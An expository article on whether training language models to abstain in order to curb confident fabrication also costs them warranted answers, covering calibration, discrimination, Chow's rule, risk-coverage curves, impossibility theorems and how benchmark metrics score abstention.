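# Does suppressing confident fabrication also suppress warranted confident assertion?

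## Fabrication, abstention and warranted assertion

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer many factual questions using information stored in their parameters during training on a large body of text. When a fact is missing, a model often invents one and states it just as confidently. This is usually called hallucination. This section is mainly concerned with fabrication, a narrower term for specific false statements that a model presents as fact without adequate grounds. Developers have tried to reduce fabrication by training models to abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". But a model that abstains more often may also withhold or weaken answers that it had good grounds to give. This raises a practical question about how far training can reduce fabrication without also suppressing warranted answers, and an older question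 about how cautious a speaker should be.

### One question, several answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's lead author. They told it to give a date only if it knew the answer. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Models seldom make this mistake about Albert Einstein, whose birthday appears often in training text.

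Models fabricate largely because training text repeats some facts much less often than others. A model first learns to predict the next word of a text. From many biographies it can learn that a date follows "was born on", but no pattern in the language determines which date belongs to an obscure person. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that in a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models make few errors about country capitals, which appear in the text many times. Later training could remove these fabrications, but common tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score.

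Some facts fall between Einstein's birthday and Kalai's, in that a model half knows them. *When to Trust Context* (2025), a study of how models weigh their memory against supplied text, measures this by drawing 32 answers to the same question and counting the share that are right. A fact is "highly known" if that share is at least 85% and "maybe known" if it is between 30% and 85%. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. The procedure also needs the correct answer in advance, which a model in use does not have. At best, the model can check whether its own attempts agree.

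Even strong models often fail to recall facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing name and letting it finish. They tested recall with four differently worded questions, two of which went from the answer back to the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out some intermediate reasoning. Whether a model "knows" a fact therefore depends partly on how the question is worded and how much reasoning is allowed. This also makes excessive caution harder to define, because an answer of "I don't know" about a stored fact may accurately reflect what the model can recall at that moment, even if a little more computation might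 have produced the answer.

Suppose a model half knows a birthday, and its most frequent answer is 30 September. It can state that date without qualification, hedge ("I think it's 30 September, but I'm not sure"), give a vaguer answer such as "sometime in autumn", or abstain. The hedge gives the same date with less confidence. The vaguer answer is less informative, but the model can still assert it confidently if it has good grounds for the season, and it may have excellent ones even when its grounds for the day are poor. The philosopher Paul Grice described the same tension in ordinary conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that a speaker can be caught between saying less than the listener wants and saying something without sufficient evidence.

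A vaguer answer can be just as true but less informative, so *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) scores accuracy and informativeness separately. An answer counts as accurate if it is correct at any acceptable level of detail. Its informativeness is 1 at the most specific level and shrinks exponentially as the answer gets coarser. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) instead ranks correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers. Of two correct answers, it ranks the more specific one higher.

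### The four outcomes

If we set aside hedges and vaguer answers for now, the two things that matter are whether the model has adequate grounds for an answer and whether it gives that answer.

| | Model asserts the answer | Model withholds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate grounds** | Warranted assertion | Over-abstention |
| **Inadequate grounds** | Fabrication if false, lucky guess if true | Appropriate abstention |

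The two failures, fabrication and over-abstention, are in opposite corners of the table. A method that only makes a model answer less often moves cases from the left column to the right in both rows. To reduce fabrication without increasing over-abstention, a method would have to move cases in the bottom row only.

Whether grounds are adequate depends on how confidently the model makes the claim. Grounds that make 30 September 60% likely support "probably 30 September" but not the flat statement. An assertion is warranted when its confidence matches the model's evidence, so a well-judged hedge belongs in the top left cell, and replacing it with "I don't know" loses information.

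Published definitions draw these distinctions differently. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) define a hallucination as any error that a model delivers without appropriate qualification. This includes errors about which the model is fully confident, which they call "honest mistakes" and expect only more knowledge to fix. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) count some hedged replies as partial abstentions. Their table of outcomes resembles the one above, except that its rows come from human labels of whether the model should answer the question. They measure over-abstention as the share of questions labelled as ones the model should answer on which it abstains. If the labels record only that a question has a known answer, this measure counts every "I don't know" as excessive,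 even from a model that has never encountered the fact. Whether a model has grounds for an answer depends on the model, so a label that is the same for all models cannot capture it.

### Correct answers and warranted answers

The bottom left cell of the table contains both true and false statements, because a guess can be right. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which applies philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, follows Robert Nozick in holding that a lucky guess is not knowledge because nothing justifies it. This distinction can be used without assuming that models have beliefs. *The Polite Liar* (2025) considers only whether the force of a statement fits the evidence the system has. If a system without access to tracking data says that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, its assertion is unjustified even if the parcel arrives that day. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds it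 likely that the models behind advanced chatbots have somewhat belief-like representations, but the table does not depend on this.

When a model answers questions from memory, nobody can inspect its evidence directly. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, instead put all the evidence in view. Qwen3-32B received small tables with one entry missing and a tool that could look the entry up. In 64 cases the missing entry could change the right answer, and in 21 of them the model gave a definite answer without looking it up. Eleven of those answers were correct and ten were wrong. The model therefore scored 54 of 64 on correctness and 43 of 64 on whether the evidence supported its answer.

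Suppose a cautious training method had made the model withhold those 21 answers. An ordinary benchmark would record the loss of eleven correct answers, even though none of them was warranted. Counting lost correct answers, the usual way to measure the downside of abstention, can therefore overstate the loss of warranted assertion. Bronder's proportions should not be applied to other settings, because the experiment paired each visible table with two hidden completions, one that made the model's answer right and one that made it wrong, so a split near one half was to be expected.

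Elsewhere the size of the overstatement depends on how easy it is to be right by luck. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's article on the research, points out that a blind guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A model that guessed a thousand unknown birthdays would get about three right, which hardly matters, but on a thousand true-or-false questions it would get about five hundred right. Most real questions fall between these, since a model can often narrow the possibilities (by inferring a country from a surname, or a century from a profession) without having grounds for an unhedged answer.

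Counting the correct answers a model withholds can also understate the loss of warranted assertions, because a well-grounded answer can be wrong, for instance when a normally reliable source misprints a date. Suppose a model withholds a hundred answers, each with a 90% chance of being right, and that this is good enough for the purpose at hand. All hundred assertions were warranted, but a benchmark would record about ninety correct answers lost and ten errors avoided. Among guesses, the same count overstates the loss. Which effect is larger depends on how confident the model was in the answers it withheld, which the count does not measure.

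The ambiguity appears in a test from Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper, which ran four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. Some of the lost correct answers were surely flukes that the model could not repeat. But a model that gets a fact right nine times in ten will follow a right answer with a wrong one about one time in ten, and the method then discards an answer the model had decent grounds for. The drop in accuracy includes both kinds of loss.

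### Truth, error and the norms of assertion

In his 1896 address *The Will to Believe*, the American philosopher William James called the pursuit of truth and the avoidance of error "two separable laws". He was responding to W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James replied that a person who believes nothing avoids every falsehood but also misses the truths. He compared Clifford's advice to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. James thought it wise to suspend judgement when nothing forces a decision and little is at stake, but he denied that evidence alone could settle which of the two aims should weigh more. A language model that answers "I don't know" to everything fully complies with Clifford's rule, but it gives no good answers. Deciding how many good answers to give up for each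 error avoided requires a value judgement that measurements of the model cannot settle.

James was writing about belief. Assertion also involves a listener, and recent philosophers have asked what entitles a speaker to state something outright. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes Timothy Williamson's answer, which is that one must assert something only if one knows it. This would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to almost any claim, and why it seems wrong to say flatly that a lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds. Jennifer Lackey's rival norm requires only that the claim be reasonable for the speaker to believe, whether or not the speaker believes it. A speaker who makes a well-grounded claim that turns out false has therefore broken Williamson's norm, though with an excuse, but not Lackey's. The table's sense of warranted assertion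 is closer to Lackey's norm, since a model has to act on the evidence it has. A rule of the form "answer when confidence is high enough" could not enforce Williamson's norm anyway, because the claim about the lottery ticket would pass any cut-off short of certainty.

### Coverage, risk and confidence

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and answered 26% incorrectly. Its coverage was therefore 48% and its risk 26 out of 48, or about 54%. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and answered 75% incorrectly, so its coverage was 99% and its risk about 76%. These are different models, so the gap in risk is not purely an effect of abstaining, but it shows that two models with nearly equal accuracy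 across all questions can differ in how often the answers they give are wrong.

A threshold is the level of confidence above which a model answers and below which it abstains. Confidence here is a number attached to an answer, such as the model's own stated estimate or the rate of agreement among repeated attempts. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if answers with higher confidence tend to be right more often. The best threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

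Calibration and discrimination are two properties of the confidence numbers that are easy to confuse. Calibration means that, over many answers, stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. In Kalai and colleagues' example, it rains on about 70% of the days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

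A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. A developer would know how often this model errs but couldn't use its scores to choose which answers to withhold. With a threshold below 0.6, the model answers every question and gets 40% of them wrong, and with a threshold above 0.6 it answers none.

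## Why withholding errors also withholds correct answers

Some of a model's wrong answers get higher confidence scores than some of its right ones. A threshold high enough to withhold those wrong answers also withholds the right answers that scored below them. A threshold could remove every error and keep every correct answer only if every right answer scored higher than every wrong one. Otherwise, the number of correct answers withheld depends on where the threshold sits and how much the scores for right and wrong answers overlap.

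### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and subtracts L points for a wrong answer. L is the error penalty. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

points. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty the threshold is 0, and the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues run the calculation in reverse: to make t the right threshold, a test should subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

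Researchers call this Chow's rule, after work Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in terms of penalties and points out that it needs less information than it seems to. If the threshold is 80%, the rule only requires knowing whether an answer is more than 80% likely to be right, not whether the likelihood is 88% or 96%.

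The rule also shows how many correct answers are withheld for each error avoided. As the threshold rises past 75%, the model begins to withhold answers with about 75% confidence. If the model is calibrated, three of every four of these are correct, so it withholds three correct answers for each error. At 50% confidence it withholds one correct answer per error, and at 90% it withholds nine. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) draws the same conclusion from Chow's analysis, that the first abstentions withhold few correct answers per error and that this number rises as the target error rate falls.

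All of this assumes that the probabilities are known, but they seldom are. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are very inaccurate.

### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model faces 100 questions and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. It is 90% confident on 50 of them, 60% confident on 30 and 20% confident on 20. It would get 45, 18 and 4 of these right.

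| Threshold | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Risk | Score if L = 1 | Score if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 67 | 33 | 33% | 34 | −32 |
| 50% | 80 | 63 | 17 | 21% | 46 | 12 |
| 75% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% | 40 | 30 |

A threshold of 75% removes 28 errors and 22 correct answers. Dropping the 20% group accounts for 16 of the errors and only 4 of the correct answers, while dropping the 60% group accounts for the other 12 errors and 18 correct answers. Whether to drop the 60% group depends on the penalty, since the model should keep it at L = 1 and drop it at L = 3.

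If 75% is the right standard for a flat assertion, none of the 22 lost answers were warranted as one. Four were lucky guesses from the 20% group. The other 18 came from the 60% group, which supports only hedged answers, and the model would have lost the chance to give thirty of those.

That conclusion depends on the standard. Someone who wants a quick suggestion for a pub quiz may be happy with a flat answer that is 60% likely to be right. It also depends on whether the 60% figure reflects all the evidence the model has. Suppose the model's internal state contains information that would split those 30 questions into 20 that it has an 85% chance of answering correctly and 10 that it has a 10% chance of answering correctly. A score of 60% for every question would still be calibrated, because 60% of the 30 answers would be right. But 20 of the withheld answers would have been well grounded,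 17 of them correct, and withholding those 20 would have been over-abstention.

Researchers disagree about how much hidden evidence of this kind exists. Some hold that models encode whether a statement is true and that better methods will extract that information. Yona and colleagues, who discuss this view, doubt that any single internal signal of truth covers the many rare facts.

### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

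Each threshold gives a coverage and a risk, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds produces the risk–coverage curve. In the example, the risk is 33% at full coverage, 21% at 80% coverage and 10% at 50% coverage. Changing the threshold only moves the model along this curve.

Better discrimination moves the curve itself. With the finer score that splits the thirty middling questions, a threshold of 75% lets through 70 answers, 62 correct and 8 wrong, a risk of 11%. With the original score, the model could answer 70 questions only by picking twenty of the thirty arbitrarily, and it would get about 57 right and 13 wrong, a risk of 19%. A perfect ranking would place all 67 correct answers above all 33 wrong ones, so the model could answer 67 questions with no errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures how far a real system falls short of that ideal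 at each level of coverage. Learning more facts also moves the curve, because the model then has fewer errors to withhold.

Comparing two methods by a single score confuses these changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and about 5% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. We can't tell from these figures which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Even withholding answers at random lowers the share of questions that a model gets wrong.

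Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at matched coverage. They adjust one method's threshold until it answers the same share of questions as the other, then compare the risk. This suits models trained to abstain, because their coverage is usually fixed, while a threshold can produce any coverage. When both methods have a full risk-coverage curve, the area under each curve summarizes its performance, and a smaller area is better.

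One can also fix the risk and compare coverage. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) observes that operators usually set an error budget, such as 5%, and want the highest coverage within it. Yona and colleagues ask for a similar comparison from anyone who claims to have reduced hallucinations, since a higher threshold alone could explain many such reductions. In the example, a developer could truthfully report that wrong answers had fallen from 33 to 5 without having improved the model.

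### Why good calibration does not solve the problem

The Brier score makes the difference between calibration and discrimination precise. It is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, despite its name, is the calibration error, or how far each level of confidence is from the accuracy at that level. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between levels of confidence, and so reflects discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. In the 100-question example, reliability is 0, resolution is 0.072 and uncertainty is 0.221, giving a Brier score of 0.149. A constant score of 67% would have the same reliability but a resolution of 0. The finer score described above would also be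 perfectly calibrated, with a resolution of 0.110.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a sharp conflict between calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in a small model, Gemma 2 2B. The model's stated confidence had an average calibration error of only 0.07, but it was close to chance at telling them apart. The model used only eight confidence values across 10,705 answers, and nearly all the answers cleared a 50% threshold. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state had a much larger calibration error, 0.22, but an AUROC of 0.88. A developer who chose between the two on calibration would have picked stated confidence, which was nearly useless for deciding what to withhold. The result may not carry over to recall from memory, because about 98% of the questions came with a passage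 containing the answer. On 164 questions without a passage, the classifier's AUROC was only about 0.62.

Developers can repair poor calibration by rescaling the confidence scores, for example by turning every 90% into 70%. Standard rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it does not change the risk–coverage curve. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that order-preserving rescaling cannot narrow the gap to a perfect ranking.

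Calibration still matters for choosing the right threshold. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems from six AI labs, found that 72% of the wrong answers with a stated confidence had one of 80% or more. A 75% threshold would let most of these errors through.

### How much a lower error rate costs

Yona and colleagues use the term "utility tax" for the correct answers that a model gives up to reduce its errors. To estimate it, they simulated 25,000 questions on which a model was wrong 25% of the time. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble those of real models, and then rescaled the scores until calibration was almost perfect. Any remaining tax therefore came from the overlap. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of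 the correct answers.

| AUROC | Correct answers discarded to cut errors from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% |

For comparison, withholding answers at random would discard 80% of the correct ones, and a perfect ranking would discard none.

The error rate in this simulation is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions, including those on which the model abstains. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model answers about 36 of every 100 questions correctly, answers 5 incorrectly and abstains on 59. So about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. To reduce that to 5%, it would have to withhold even more correct answers.

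The percentages also depend on the shapes of the two distributions. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so two models with the same AUROC can lose different shares of their correct answers at a strict threshold. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve. The scores in the 100-question example have an AUROC of 0.81, and cutting the errors from 33 to 5 also withheld a third of the correct answers, which is roughly in line with the simulation.

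### Do the estimates hold for newer models?

The simulation's relevance depends on how realistic its AUROC values are. Yona and colleagues collected measurements from earlier studies of factual questions and found that most fell between 0.70 and 0.85. In one study, AUROC averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. These models are old by late 2026 standards.

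Most newer measurements fall in or near the same range. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models to answer up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and to give their confidence in each answer. AUROC ranged from 0.50 for the small Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 0.65. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested more recent models on questions about satellite images and found AUROCs of 0.79 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.76 for GPT-6 Sol.

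Neither of those tests requires a model to recall a fact without being given options or other material. The recent tests that do use small models. For three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, *The First Token Knows* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.70 for confidence stated in words and 0.82 for a signal computed from the probabilities of the answer's first word or word fragment. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) reports values from 0.69 to 0.89 for two models of 3 billion parameters, depending on the model and the method.

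A few AUROCs are higher. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the best of six models designed to output probabilities for a set of options reached 0.90. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 reached 0.92, but it made only about six errors in 108 trials, so the figure is imprecise. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same trials, so its AUROC is undefined. As models improve, tests need harder questions to produce enough errors to measure discrimination.

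None of these results reaches 0.95, the level at which the simulated tax becomes small. The tax on obscure facts is probably still substantial for the strongest current models, but these studies do not measure it directly.

AUROC can also rise for more than one reason. Cacioli took questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence and checked how its successor answered them. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77, mainly because the newer model got 83% of those questions right. Its confidence barely fell on the ones it still got wrong. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80. The newer model corrected only 35% of the confident errors, but its average confidence on the rest fell from 89% to 81%. Only the Opus result is clear evidence of better self-assessment. Over the next two Opus versions, accuracy kept rising while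 AUROC stayed flat, which fits Yona and colleagues' argument that recent progress on factual questions has come mostly from storing more facts.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Yona and colleagues also cite mathematical results as evidence that fabrication cannot, even in theory, be reduced below some minimum rate. Two of the main results are narrower than that claim.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study a model that has only learned to predict text. One of their examples is a post about who ate what for lunch, and where. New posts keep describing new lunches, so a good predictor must give some probability to lunches that its training text never mentioned. Nothing in the text reveals which of these took place, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost every new lunch that the model generates is false. The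 share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often new facts will turn up. This gives a lower bound:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

As already mentioned, if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model will get at least about 20% wrong. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that the world does not change, that each document states at most one such fact and that nobody prompts the model. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so the bound does not cover arithmetic. The bound also gives little reason to expect invented references to well-known papers, because those papers appear in the text many times.

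In this theorem, "calibration" means that the model generates statements about as often as they occur in natural text, and does not concern its confidence in an answer. A model can therefore escape the bound by abstaining. If it answers "I don't know" to half of all questions, it is miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because ordinary text rarely contains so many such replies. The confidence behind its remaining answers can still be perfectly calibrated, as in the 100-question example. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

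Kalai and colleagues (2025) extend the bound to models that receive prompts and to training text that includes some "I don't know" replies. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, which are trained only to predict text. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise abstained would never fabricate. It would avoid the bound by leaving most questions unanswered.

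*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) treats the valid statements as an unknown infinite set from which a learner sees only examples. A model is consistent if it eventually produces only valid statements it has not seen, and it has breadth if it can eventually produce all of them. A model that only ever outputs "I am a language model" makes no false statements but has no breadth. The paper proves that, for most interesting collections of possible sets, no model in a broad class can have both properties. This class includes all models that generate text one piece at a time. Such a model could be used to identify the unknown set exactly, which earlier work had shown to be impossible from valid examples alone.

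The theorem does not apply to a system that abstains at the expense of breadth, and a question-answering system may not need breadth in this sense. It has to answer the questions for which it has good grounds, but it doesn't have to be able to produce every true sentence. The theorem also assumes that the learner never sees an example labelled as false. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with such examples, both properties can be achieved for any countable collection, which suggests that feedback on errors during later training could help.

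Yona and colleagues say this theorem proves that reducing hallucinations below a critical level requires a drastic loss of diversity. That overstates the result, because under the paper's definition a model lacks breadth if there is even one unseen valid statement it can never produce. Kalavasis and colleagues list as an open problem how much valid output a model must give up for a given rate of false output. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes a weaker notion of breadth, introduced by Kleinberg and Wei, that measures the share of valid statements a model covers. Kleinberg and Wei designed an algorithm that eventually stops making false statements and still covers a substantial share of the valid ones.

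Later theory has not established a general rate at which allowing more false statements increases breadth, the range of valid statements a model can produce. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs cases in which allowing more false statements does not increase breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) shows that when a model must also cover valid statements in a timely way, allowing a small and shrinking rate of false ones makes breadth possible. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that impossibility results of this type come from incomplete information alone, so they apply to any architecture. For the same reason, they give no estimate of how many correct answers a particular model must withhold to avoid a particular number of errors.

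## How evaluations score an answer that is withheld

Most benchmarks don't state an error penalty, but every scoring rule implies one. The points a rule assigns to a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention determine how confident a model must be for answering to raise its expected score.

### What each metric makes an abstention worth

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 short questions mentioned earlier. A grading model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its grader can also mark a reply partially correct. The table gives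 the main metrics for a model with *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *a* abstentions. It leaves out partially correct answers.

| Metric | Formula | Answering helps when the chance of being right is above | Score for never answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + i + a) | 0% | 0 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | c / (c + i) | the model's current accuracy on attempted questions | undefined |
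| F1 | 2c / (2c + 2i + a) | half the model's current F1 | 0 |
| Net score | (c − i) / (c + i + a) | 50% | 0 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | i / (i + a) | no level; answering never helps | 0%, the best possible |

Accuracy counts an abstention as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Accuracy on attempted questions, which is one minus the risk, ignores abstentions. Another answer raises this score on average only if it is more likely to be right than the average answer already given. A model is therefore most likely to get a perfect score by answering one easy question and skipping the rest.

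SimpleQA's F1 is the harmonic mean of these two figures. A model can raise its expected F1 by guessing whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current F1, because each extra answer adds 1 to the denominator of the F1 formula and, on average, twice that chance to the numerator. GPT-4o's F1 on SimpleQA was 38%, so any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right would have raised it on average. Wei and colleagues describe this loophole, which they credit to Kalai, but they put the cut-off too high, at 50%.

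Net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. Jackson and colleagues multiply this score by 100 and call it the Omniscience Index. Wei and colleagues also recommend subtracting a penalty for each error, with the size of the penalty left to choice. They note that none of the eight models they tested would have scored above zero with a penalty of 9.

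The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. Jackson and colleagues intend it to show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. But the formula treats every question the model didn't answer correctly as one it didn't know, even if it knew the answer and withheld it. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 25. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it also withheld 25 of its correct answers, the rate would fall to 33%, even though it made the same number of errors. If it instead learned and gave the correct answers to the 25 questions it had skipped, the rate would rise to 100%.

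### The same results under five metrics

Wei and colleagues published SimpleQA results for eight models that were current in 2024. The table runs four of them through all five metrics and adds an imaginary model that never answers. All figures are percentages except the net score, which is in points. (The paper prints 38.0 for GPT-4o's accuracy on attempted questions, but its counts give 38.6.)

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy on attempted | F1 | Net score | Hallucination rate |
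|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 47.0 | 44.8 | −5.4 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 38.4 | −22.6 | 98.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 44.5 | 35.0 | −7.2 | 50.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 20.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 | 20.7 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o comes second on accuracy and F1 but last on net score. Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest accuracy of the four real models and also the lowest hallucination rate. It answered only a quarter of the questions and got four-fifths of those answers wrong, the highest risk of the four. The model that never answers scores better than all of them on net score and hallucination rate.

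Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the net score. Only three of the 36 models in their first round scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth. They reply that no real model came close to this, since even the one that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions. But any model with a negative net score can improve it by withholding some of its answers at random. GPT-4o would have moved from −22.6 to about −11 by discarding half of its answers this way. A model can also do very well on the hallucination rate with little knowledge. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate.

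Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract half a point per error, which would change how some models rank. In their first results, GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, or about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, or about 22 wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per error, Haiku ranks higher, scoring about −6 to GPT-5's −10. Halving the penalty puts GPT-5 ahead, with about 14 points to Haiku's 5. The test results can't determine which penalty is right, because that depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who receives it.

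The choice of questions also affects how abstaining scores. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one of four responses from older OpenAI models got wrong, and Artificial Analysis also filters for difficulty. Models make many errors on such questions, so abstaining seems to lose few correct answers. The same tendency to abstain could lose many more on everyday questions.

Strict penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are flawed, for example because reputable sources disagree. A model that was always right might get 3% of its answers marked wrong, and with a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, its score would drop from 1 to 0.70.

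None of the five metrics gives credit for expressing the right amount of doubt. SimpleQA's grader treats "I think it's X, but I'm not sure" the same as a flat statement of X, correct if X is right and incorrect if X is wrong. A vague figure such as "around 100k", when the answer is 120k, counts as not attempted. In AA-Omniscience, a partially correct answer adds nothing to the net score. The two graders differ on replies that begin with a disclaimer. AA-Omniscience's instructions count "I don't know, but it could be A or B" as not attempted, so a model can offer guesses this way without being penalized if they are wrong, but it gets no credit if one of them is right.

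### Why guessing is optimal on most benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper proves that guessing is always the best policy under binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct response and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. The model assigns each possible answer a probability of being accepted. These probabilities must add up to at least 1, because it is given that the grader will accept at least one answer that isn't an abstention. If the number of possible answers is finite, at least one of them has a probability above zero. Giving that answer earns more than zero on average, even if only slightly, while abstaining earns exactly zero.

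The proof holds whatever the model believes, even if those beliefs are poorly calibrated. It assumes that the question has an answer, so it doesn't cover tests such as BBQ, a benchmark for social bias in which "can't be determined" is often the correct choice. The proof also concerns only what maximizes a score. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers tune and select models by such scores and so end up with models that guess. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it directly.

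Binary grading was common across four influential leaderboards examined in June 2025. Of the ten distinct benchmarks they contained, nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". Two of the leaderboards combine existing benchmarks. The other two are SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

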